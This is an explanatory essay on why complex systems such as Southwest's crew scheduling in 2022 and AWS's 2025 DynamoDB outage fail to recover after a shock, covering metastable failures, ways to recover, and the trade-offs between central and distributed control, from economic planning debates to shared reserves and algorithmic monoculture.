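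If each 20-minute interval changes the situation of 10% of the crews, 19% of the assignments from a 40-minute run are wrong by the time it finishes. Staff may be able to correct these by hand. But a larger backlog usually takes longer to solve, and if the run takes 200 minutes, 65% of the assignments are wrong. Each wrong assignment can leave a flight without a crew, and cancelling that flight strands more people, who add to the next run's backlog.

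On an ordinary day, the solver can plan from where crews are expected to be in 40 minutes, because they mostly follow the timetable. Those predictions fail when the airline is cancelling flights all day. A faster solver helps only if crews can also report their positions quickly. If a pilot waits three hours on the phone to report a position, the solver's information about that pilot is three hours out of date, however fast it runs.

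### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott hit most US airlines just before Christmas 2022, but Southwest took much longer to recover than its rivals. From 21 December to 2 January, it cancelled or significantly delayed over 16,900 flights, affecting more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023).

Two witnesses gave the Senate Commerce Committee detailed accounts in February 2023, both titled *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, gave the airline's version, and Murray (2023), president of the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association, gave the pilots' version.

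The storm closed most of Southwest's operation at Denver and Chicago Midway for about a day and a half each. A quarter of the airline's flight crews start and end their work at those two airports. Watterson explains that crews generally work in three-day sequences of flights, so a crew that cannot start also leaves its later flights uncovered. If a crew flies four flights a day, one missed start can affect 12 flights in cities the storm never reached.

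Southwest used separate tools to repair its schedule. Murray describes an in-house program called the Baker, which rerouted aircraft and passengers but largely ignored crews. Another tool, SkySolver, reassigned the pilots and flight attendants. The Baker could therefore produce a plan that worked well for the aircraft but had no crews available to fly it, and SkySolver's plan could contradict the Baker's.

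Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before departure. As conditions worsened, it began cancelling them one after another at short notice. Crew schedulers could not record the changes fast enough, and without up-to-date records the software could not reassign crews. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, later said in an interview quoted by Murray that the software "was having to solve problems that were already in the past".

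Staff then tried to match crews and aircraft by hand. Some crew members reported waiting eight hours or more on the phone for instructions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022). Over Christmas, crew schedulers told dispatchers they could not take any more enquiries.

Southwest executives thought several times that they had regained control. Jordan told the Journal that an airline normally recovers by continuing to fly, and is in decent shape after three or four days. This time, aircraft waiting for crews filled the gates that arriving aircraft needed. The airline cancelled more flights to prevent gridlock, which undid the crew plans staff had just made.

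On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. It stopped selling the remaining seats and used the time to move crews and aircraft into position. Pilots flew 517 flights without passengers, many on routes where the passenger service had been cancelled. Southwest returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems.

#### Where the two accounts differ

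Both sides agree that Southwest had enough people. Southwest Airlines (2023) says in its final summary of the event that it was fully staffed. Murray calculates that from 1,000 to more than 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers to reach other assignments. As with the unused reactors in Spain, the operator had a reserve but could not use it in time.

Watterson and Murray disagree about the cause. Watterson blames an exceptional storm, too little winter equipment and poor communication between departments. He says the crew software kept working but could not clear a large backlog of broken schedules. Murray blames outdated processes and years of underinvestment, and says the union had warned management since 2014. He points to October 2021, when storms in Florida led to a similar breakdown with over 2,200 cancellations.

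Each witness had an interest in his version, since Southwest faced government scrutiny and the union negotiates with its management. The 2021 breakdown is good evidence for the union's version, because it shows that a much smaller storm could overwhelm the same scheduling process. Murray adds that other airlines used SkySolver during Elliott without trouble, which suggests that the program was not the only cause. But Southwest's aircraft fly from city to city instead of returning to a main hub, so its crews may have been harder to reschedule.

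Watterson calls the reset a success, but Murray says Southwest cut its schedule "with an axe", cancelling flights it considered uncrewed although nearly all of them had a captain and first officer assigned. Those assignments may not have been usable, because an assigned pilot could have been in another city. A more careful cut would have required accurate crew records, which the airline no longer had.

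#### What the penalty covered

The Transportation Department imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for inadequate telephone help, late flight notices and late or improper refunds. Southwest had to pay $35 million in cash. The department credited it with $33 million for frequent-flyer points already given to passengers and $72 million in return for $90 million of future vouchers. The department closed its investigation into unrealistic scheduling without deciding whether Southwest had broken the rules, and the airline denied all the violations.

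The penalty was small compared with the total cost, which Southwest put at around $825 million, according to The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023). By December 2025, the airline had paid $24 million of the cash. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) replaced the last $11 million with a credit for the $112.4 million that Southwest had spent on its operations centre, including better tools for recovering aircraft and crew schedules.

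The department justified the credit by citing Southwest's rank among the ten largest US airlines. The airline came third for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. This is weak evidence that the new tools could handle another mass cancellation, because Watterson reported that Southwest had already ranked third for punctuality in January 2023, only weeks after the breakdown.

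### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a similar breakdown on 19 and 20 October 2025. It affected the company's data centres in northern Virginia for about 14 and a half hours. The details come from the company's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

A stale plan triggered the failure. One program regularly planned how to distribute traffic for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. Three copies of a second program independently applied the plans by updating the list of network addresses. Each copy checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

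One copy ran unusually slowly, and while it worked, another applied a newer plan. The slow copy's check was out of date, so it overwrote the newer plan with its own. The other copy then ran a routine clean-up, which identified the old plan as obsolete and deleted it. This left the database with no addresses, and none of the three copies could repair the list.

Staff restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., after about two and a half hours, but other parts of the system took almost 12 hours more to recover. The delay came mainly from a program that manages the physical servers. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary right to manage it that must be renewed regularly, and can start new virtual machines only where the lease is valid. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the failure began. Virtual machines already running were unaffected.

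When the database came back, the program tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. AWS, which calls this state "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it, and engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m., they began limiting new requests and restarting selected machines that ran the program, which emptied those machines' queues. By 5:28 a.m., every server had a lease.

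#### How a queue can stop all progress

A simplified example shows why emptying the queue worked. Suppose 1,200 servers all request leases at once, the manager can process 100 requests a minute in order of arrival, and each request expires after five minutes.

In the first five minutes, 500 servers get their leases. The requests from the other 700 expire, and those servers apply again. The manager works through the 700 expired requests first, which takes until minute 12, but the new requests expire at minute 10. The servers apply a third time, and by then 900 expired requests are ahead of them, so the manager never grants another lease even though it is working at full speed.

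If engineers empty the queue and let 400 servers apply, then the remaining 300, the manager grants all 700 leases in seven minutes with no extra capacity. A manager that discarded expired requests without processing them would also have recovered by itself, finishing all 1,200 leases in 12 minutes.

Once AWS could start new virtual machines, the backlog moved to the system that connects them to the network. That system had to process the delayed changes and did not catch up until 10:36 a.m. Some machines entered service before their connections were ready. Automatic health checks failed on them intermittently, so the health-check system kept removing working equipment and putting it back. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. and lifted the last limits on new requests for virtual machines at 1:50 p.m.

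The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* notes that AWS's summary did not explain why the outage took so long to resolve. The account shows that most of the delay came after the original fault was gone, but it cannot show how much sooner a prepared team would have restored service.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) defines it as a failure in which a shock reduces the amount of work a system completes, and the system does not recover when the shock ends. In an ordinary overload, performance recovers once demand returns to normal. In a metastable failure, the system can handle normal demand if it starts with an empty queue but stays stuck if it starts with a long one.

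In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021) proposed the framework after a decade of experience with very large systems. They found that metastable failures can occur without broken hardware, wrong settings or software bugs, and that the root cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability. For example, retrying a failed request helps when one request gets lost, but when thousands fail together, the retries keep the system overloaded.

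Later work suggests the problem is common. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports from large and small organisations and studied 22 cases in depth. Organisations choose which incidents to describe publicly, so these reports can't be used to estimate reliably how often such failures occur.

Brooker (2021) praised the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems. That criticism supports applying the idea outside computing, though each case needs its own evidence.

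The AWS lease backlog fits the definition closely. A software bug started the outage, but the collapse continued after staff had repaired the addresses, and it ended when they reduced the work in the queue. In the Southwest case, cancellations put crews out of place, so more flights lacked crews and were cancelled. The airline ran a full schedule on 30 December with largely the same staff and tools, so the normal workload alone cannot explain the breakdown. This case fits less closely, however, because the storm was still moving east while the backlog grew, and the weather had improved by the restart.

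Spare capacity that stops delays from growing makes a backlog less likely to form, but clearing one after this kind of failure can take much more. In the lease example, a capacity of 100 requests a minute would be ample if only 20 servers a minute needed a lease, but it was too little when all 1,200 applied at once.

### Six steps back to normal

The first step is to detect that plans are stale. Operators should record when each plan's data were collected and check each instruction again just before carrying it out. In the crew example, that would catch the 19% of assignments that are wrong and keep the rest. AWS checked only once, at the start of a process that could take a long time. Repeated checks slow the work, and every rejected instruction leaves a gap that someone has to fill. Operators therefore also need a threshold for giving up on the solver, such as a third of its assignments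 being already wrong when they arrive.

The next step is to reduce the load until schedules are repaired faster than they break. Suppose an airline has 1,000 broken crew schedules and 50 schedulers who can each fix one in ten minutes, or 300 an hour in total. If cancellations break another 350 an hour, the backlog grows by 50 an hour. If the airline operates fewer flights and only 50 schedules break each hour, the backlog clears in four hours.

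A reset harms passengers whose flights might have operated. Southwest went from a holiday peak of about 4,000 departures a day to about 1,500, so three days of the reduced schedule meant up to 7,500 cancellations, which explains why executives hesitated. An airline might face a choice between resetting now, which cancels 7,500 flights, and continuing for another three days, which cancels 3,000. If it continues and fails to recover, it will have to reset anyway and cancel 10,500 in total. Continuing therefore leads to fewer cancellations on average only if the chance of recovery is above 40%. After an ordinary storm it probably is, but each false recovery should lower the estimate.

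Operators may also have to freeze or split the system. If the airline holds crews where they are, so that only 1% of their situations change every 20 minutes, a plan that takes 40 minutes to compute is 98% correct when it is finished. But held aircraft occupy gates, and crews can run out of legal working hours while they wait. Splitting the network makes each problem smaller. If the solver's running time grows with the square of the number of crews, dividing the crews into four equal regions and solving the regions in parallel cuts the time from 40 minutes to 2.5. But the regions can then no longer share spare crews, which is one of the main benefits of a single plan.

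Operators may need to freeze automatic responses too. When AWS switched off the automatic removal of equipment, it brought working machines back into service but accepted the risk that failed machines would stay in service.

If the solver still cannot keep up, operators should switch to the fallback, a simpler way of running the system that they prepared in advance. Southwest's staff processed changes by hand, but there were far too many. A better fallback for an airline might be a reduced timetable in which each crew flies out from its home base and returns the same day. This would use aircraft less efficiently and leave some cities without flights. The airline would also have to keep the timetable up to date and train people to run it, even in years when nobody needs it.

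The system should then restart in stages, at a pace that its slowest part can manage. Clearing one queue can flood the next, as AWS found with network connections, so its engineers kept limits on new requests for hours after the leases were back. They also delayed less urgent work on another service to prioritise customers waiting for an immediate answer. Staging prolongs the disruption for whoever comes last, and someone has to decide who that will be. Restarting everything at once is faster if it works, but risks recreating the backlog.

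Recovery is easier if the operator has rehearsed it. AWS had already tested its server manager at large scale and is now adding tests of the recovery process. Southwest Airlines has trained extra employees to help crew schedulers in a crisis, set clearer criteria for escalating a problem and installed an upgrade that handles backlogs of broken schedules. Murray asked for full-scale simulations that include frontline staff, who would know, for example, that crews cannot reach the scheduling desk by phone.

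Rehearsals take staff away from other work, and a test on a live system can cause the outage it is meant to prevent, so it is easier to start with models. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. The paper demonstrates the approach on a simple example, and a model can include only the feedback loops its builders know about. Bronson and colleagues regarded protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem. Some rehearsals should therefore begin with a large backlog and no explanation of its cause, so that staff practise cutting the load before they have a diagnosis.

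## Deciding how much to control from one place

Splitting an airline's network into regions makes a broken schedule easier to repair, but the regions can no longer share spare crews. Designers face the same trade-off before anything has gone wrong. One controller can send every resource where it does the most good, if it has enough information and keeps working. Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether a state could have enough information to plan a whole economy.

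### Could a planner know enough?

FEE's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, a translation of a 1920 essay by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, gives the example of a proposed railway. The railway would make transport cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machines. Planners can weigh the savings against these resources only in a common unit. Money prices provide one, but only if people buy and sell mines, machines and materials. Mises argued that if the state owns them all, planners can only guess whether the railway is worth building.

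He accepted that a state-owned business can still calculate if the economy around it has markets. Most central optimisers are in that position. A grid operator, for example, can take the price of gas from a market. The objection is stronger for things nobody sells, such as the voltage control that Spain's balancing process left out.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) summarises the reply of the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who argued that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in short supply and lowering them for goods in surplus. Thirty years later, Lange thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, though he conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

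The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, a pioneer of linear programming, showed that an optimal plan implies a price for each scarce resource. This shadow price is the gain from having one more unit of the resource. In the city's $9,000 plan, one more megawatt of line capacity would replace gas at $50 with hydro at $20, so its shadow price is $30 an hour. An engineer who knew only that figure could tell that an upgrade is worthwhile at $20 an hour per megawatt but not at $40.

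In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) accepted that nobody could centralise an economy "up to the last nail". He wanted local managers to make many decisions, using values calculated for the whole economy. He also listed obstacles, including poor data, actual prices that differ from the calculated ones, and the difficulty of giving people a reason to report honestly.

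Hayek had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the data for such a calculation never exist in one place. A shipper earns a living by knowing which ships are about to sail half empty. Official statistics lose this detail because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the ship would have left by the time a report reached the planners. Prices let people adjust with much less information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

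Hayek and Kantorovich both wanted a few numbers to guide local decisions, but they disagreed about whether a central office could calculate those numbers from reports. For Hayek, the choice between central and local control depended on whether it is easier to send local knowledge to the centre or to send local people the information they need to coordinate their plans. This is also a useful test for engineered systems. A power station can report its output to a control room within seconds, but Southwest could not find out where its crews were.

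### How long would the plan take to compute?

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) estimates the computing time needed to plan the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union had about 12 million different products in 1983. A plan must also specify where each one is, because a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk. With 1,000 places, the plan has 12 billion variables.

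The best guaranteed methods for linear programs take time that grows roughly with n^3.5, where n is the number of variables, so a thousandfold increase in n multiplies the time by about 30 billion. A computer that could solve the problem for 12 million variables in one second would need about 1,000 years for 12 billion. Calculating only the prices would not help, because no known method finds them faster than the plan itself.

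This is a worst-case estimate, and a real economy might have a structure that makes it easier to plan. The most promising structure would be a division into parts that hardly affect each other, but Shalizi argues that all production competes for the same labour. A computer 1,000 times faster, or about ten doublings in speed, would finish the calculation in a year, though by then much of the plan would be out of date.

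*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) favours planning in physical quantities and claims that even opponents of planning no longer see computing power as the obstacle. It concedes that Hayek's problem remains, because a planner would not know what to compute. For a grid or an airline, which are far smaller than an economy, knowing what to compute matters more than computing power.

Shalizi's other argument holds however good computers become. Someone has to decide how many towels are worth one more nappy, and make similar choices for millions of other products. Voters could debate a summary of the plan, but the officials who filled in the details would still be choosing between people's interests. A firm avoids most of this difficulty by maximising profit. Shalizi therefore thinks planning can work in limited domains, and most systems run by central optimisers are limited domains.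 He is just as critical of markets, because they give more weight to the wishes of people with more money.

Fernández Salguero tried to compare planning and markets in simulated economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. On a score that combined 11 kinds of harm, the planner averaged 0.10 and two versions of a market averaged 0.27 and 0.31 (lower is better). But the simulation gave the planner information about which inputs each sector needed, in effect much of the knowledge that Hayek said a planner would lack. The market firms did not use this information, and in a representative economy 41% of sectors had no firm. The simulation also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Fernández Salguero concludes that the results do not show that planning is better.

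### Does AI change the answer?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI strengthens the case for making decisions centrally, because it can record know-how that existed only in people's heads and lets headquarters process much more information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. But firms can grow for many other reasons, so such evidence cannot establish that AI is the cause.

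In the Khaleej Times article *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu writes that Hayek would probably say even an extremely powerful language model would miss any knowledge that cannot enter statistics. But Acemoglu doubts that markets will keep information dispersed, because a few very large companies are building the models.

AI weakens Hayek's argument most where local knowledge is recorded, such as in sensor readings or maintenance notes. But it does not give anyone a reason to report honestly. A factory manager who expects a higher target after reporting spare capacity will hide that capacity, whether an official or a language model reads the report.

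Some auctions solve this problem by giving bidders no reason to misstate what an item is worth to them. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a machine is worth $100 to a bidder, bidding $120 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $100 and $120, and the bidder then pays more than the machine is worth. A bid of $80 makes a difference only when the best rival bid is between $80 and $100, and the bidder then loses a machine it could have bought for less than $100. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) uses auctions to illustrate that a decision can be computed centrally even when the information for it is dispersed.

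### Sharing one reserve

Pooling reserves is one of the strongest reasons for central control. Suppose demand forecast errors in each of four regions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 MW. A region that holds two standard deviations (200 MW) in reserve runs short 2.3% of the time, and four such reserves total 800 MW.

If the regions are independent, their errors partly cancel. The total has a standard deviation of √(4 × 100²), or 200 MW, so a shared reserve of 400 MW gives the same 2.3%. If every pair of regions has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the total is

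100 × √(4 + 12r)

With r = 0.5, the standard deviation is 316 MW, so the 400 MW reserve covers only 1.26 standard deviations and the chance of a shortfall is 10.3%. The table also gives the average shortfall, counting hours without one as zero.

| Reserve | Chance that any region runs short, independent | Average shortfall, independent | Chance that any region runs short, r = 0.5 | Average shortfall, r = 0.5 |
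|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, 800 MW in total | 8.8% | 3.4 MW | 7.2% | 3.4 MW |
| Pooled, 400 MW | 2.3% | 1.7 MW | 10.3% | 15.5 MW |
| Pooled, 632 MW | 0.08% | 0.04 MW | 2.3% | 2.7 MW |
| Pooled, 800 MW | 0.003% | under 0.01 MW | 0.6% | 0.6 MW |

Pooling the full 800 MW is safer in both cases than keeping it separate. The danger comes from halving the reserve on a wrong assumption about correlation. With separate reserves, the average shortfall doesn't depend on the correlation. A planner who knows that r is 0.5 can still save 168 MW by pooling.

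The correlation r is rarely constant. *Resource allocation pattern in infrastructure networks* (Kim and Motter, 2008) distinguishes independent fluctuations from synchronised ones, which can come from weather, seasons or collective behaviour. A cold spell can push r towards 1, and at r = 1 pooling saves nothing.

A shared reserve also needs working links between the regions. If the links fail and each region is left with a quarter of the 400 MW, each has a 16% chance of running short. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one region runs short is 50%.

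### Does central control cause fragility?

Systems without a central controller can collapse too. The delay and inventory models produce cascades even though no one in them plans for the whole system. In Texas, the owners of power stations and gas wells had made their own decisions about protecting them against the cold.

Markets can also be unstable. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics*, point to business cycles and the "beer game", a classroom exercise in which each player runs one stage of a supply chain. Players react to old information, so their orders swing up and down. Similarly, in stop-and-go traffic, drivers who each try to get ahead slow everyone down.

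Kim and Motter link a network's vulnerability to large failures with a lack of central optimisation. In their model, each part's capacity balances its own chance of overload against its own cost. The busiest parts end up with the smallest percentage of spare capacity and the highest chance of overload. A planner for the whole network could reverse this pattern, accepting more small failures in quiet places to prevent large ones. In the real networks Kim and Motter studied, the busiest parts also have the smallest percentage of spare capacity. They did not compare these networks with centrally planned ones, so their data are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it.

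Central control creates a different risk, because many parts can depend on one component. At AWS, three copies of one program relied on the same list of addresses, and none of them could repair the list. Extra copies protect against a broken machine but not against a mistake in something they share.

### When everyone uses the same model

Separate organisations can create the same dependence without a central controller if they buy the same software. Suppose each of the four regions has its own forecasting model, which makes a serious error on 5% of days, and the pooled reserve can cover such errors in two regions at once. If the errors are independent, three or more regions are wrong together on 0.05% of days. The regions then all switch to the same model, which is seriously wrong on only 2% of days. Each region's forecasts improve, but the reserve now fails about 40 times as often, on 2%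 of days, because the shared model is a common cause of errors in all four regions at once.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a model can do harm even without an unusual shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each uses either its own ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

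Suppose two firms are each hiring one person, and only one of the three candidates is suitable. Each firm's reviewers rank that person first 50% of the time and second or third 25% of the time each. If the first firm picks the wrong person, the second firm, ranking independently, still picks the right one from the remaining two 62.5% of the time. There is therefore an 81% chance that one of the firms hires the suitable candidate.

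The algorithm ranks the right person first 58% of the time and second or third 21% of the time each. If both firms use it, one of them succeeds only when the right person is in the first two places, which happens 79% of the time. Each firm would still choose the algorithm:

| Other firm uses | Chance of hiring the right person with own reviewers | Chance with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewers | 40.6% | 46.1% |
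| The algorithm | 38.1% | 39.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, but when both choose it, each firm's chance falls from 40.6% to 39.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this with Braess' paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower. They prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, such a case exists for any level of human accuracy.

The harm in this example is small and occurs only within a narrow range of algorithm accuracy. If the algorithm ranks the right person first more than 62.5% of the time, sharing it gives better results than using independent reviewers. Below about 56%, at least one firm would do better to keep its own reviewer. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". It leaves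 open how much harm monoculture does in other models.

A small average loss can still fall on the same people every time. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this "outcome homogenization". If five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, one good applicant in 100,000 gets no loan. If all five use the same model, one in ten gets no loan, although each lender's error rate is unchanged.

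### Four designs compared

The four regions could organise their power supply in several ways. The reserves below assume a correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Reserve | Loss in normal times | Gain in a crisis | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller with a pooled reserve | 632 MW, wherever it is cheapest | Least | Can send the whole reserve to the worst-hit region | The controller, the links and the forecast are shared |
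| Central plan with local reserves | 632 MW, split equally | Some reserve is in expensive places | Each region can respond if it loses contact with the centre | A region cut off from the others runs short 6% of the time |
| Separable islands | 800 MW, split equally | More reserve, local control rooms and limits on imports | Other regions can disconnect from one that is failing | Regions cannot help each other once separated |
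| Prices with central clearing | Whatever the operator buys | Extra payments and volatile prices | Finds help the operator did not know about | Too slow for a fault that spreads in seconds |

#### Local reserves and islands

Splitting the reserve equally between regions costs little if their plants have similar costs. It costs more when a region is like the city, where the cheap hydro plants are outside and only the expensive plants inside can supply a reserve that doesn't depend on the lines.

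Separable islands stay connected on ordinary days, so they still benefit from pooling. They need another 168 MW of reserve for each to manage alone. If reserve costs $10 an hour per megawatt, as with the oil plant, this adds about $15 million a year. If separating in time would prevent a $1 billion blackout, the extra reserve pays for itself when the chance of such a blackout is above 1.5% a year.

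Islands must also limit how much they import. A region with 200 MW of reserve that loses 150 MW of imports when it disconnects has only 50 MW left for forecast errors, so it has a 31% chance of running short. It would have to replace some of those imports with local power on ordinary days. If local power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour, replacing 100 MW costs $3,000 an hour, far more than the extra reserve costs.

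Separation has a further drawback when only one region is in trouble. Disconnecting would protect the other three, but staying connected might have allowed them to keep the fourth from failing. Operators therefore need to decide in advance which faults justify separation.

#### Prices with central clearing

In an electricity market with central clearing, generator owners offer power at a price and an optimiser selects the cheapest workable combination. This arrangement uses Kantorovich's shadow prices while leaving much of the local knowledge with the owners.

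Suppose that, in the 340 MW heatwave, a factory owner in the city knows that some machines can stop for an hour at a cost of $80 per megawatt-hour. If the owner offers to cut 20 MW at that price, the city pays $1,600 to close the gap. Getting the 20 MW from the oil plant would cost $2,800, including the $1,000 for keeping it hot. Without the offer, a central planner would have no reason to know about the cheaper option.

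Prices alone do not always determine how much each plant should produce. In the $9,000 plan, the price in the city is $50, which exactly covers the gas plant's costs. Its owner earns the same from producing nothing as from producing 120 MW, so the operator still has to order the 100 MW the city needs.

Fixed costs are harder to handle. If the oil plant supplies the last 20 MW in the heatwave and the price equals its running cost of $90, the plant earns $1,800 but costs $2,800. Its owner won't start it unless the operator pays the $1,000 difference or lets the price rise to $140. Shalizi points out that fixed costs cause problems for both planners and markets.

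Central clearing also keeps a single point of control. If the clearing software fails, the owners' offers remain, but nothing combines them. A market that clears every five minutes could not have stopped the Spanish collapse, which took 27 seconds.

#### Different decisions at different levels

A system can use several of these designs at once. Where each decision should be made depends mainly on how far its effects reach and whether the centre can get the necessary information in time. Starting the oil plant affects the whole city's reserve and takes hours, so a central operator can decide. A device that protects a line from overheating has to act before anyone in a control room could respond. But the centre should still check the settings of all such devices together, because in Spain the settings of separate plants helped turn one disconnection into many.

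The centre can also leave routine decisions to local staff and step in only when something unusual happens. Fernández Salguero describes Project Cybersyn, an attempt to do this in Chile under President Salvador Allende. Factories sent in frequent reports, and statistical checks picked out the exceptions that needed attention from higher levels. The project had political, material and technical limits, so its history doesn't clearly show whether the idea works.

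Reporting only exceptions can hide a shared problem. Suppose each of the four regions handles its own shortages and alerts the centre only when one exceeds 150 MW. If all four are short by 140 MW, none of them alerts the centre, although their combined shortage of 560 MW exceeds a pooled reserve of 400 MW. The centre therefore needs to monitor the total as well, even if it leaves most decisions to the regions.
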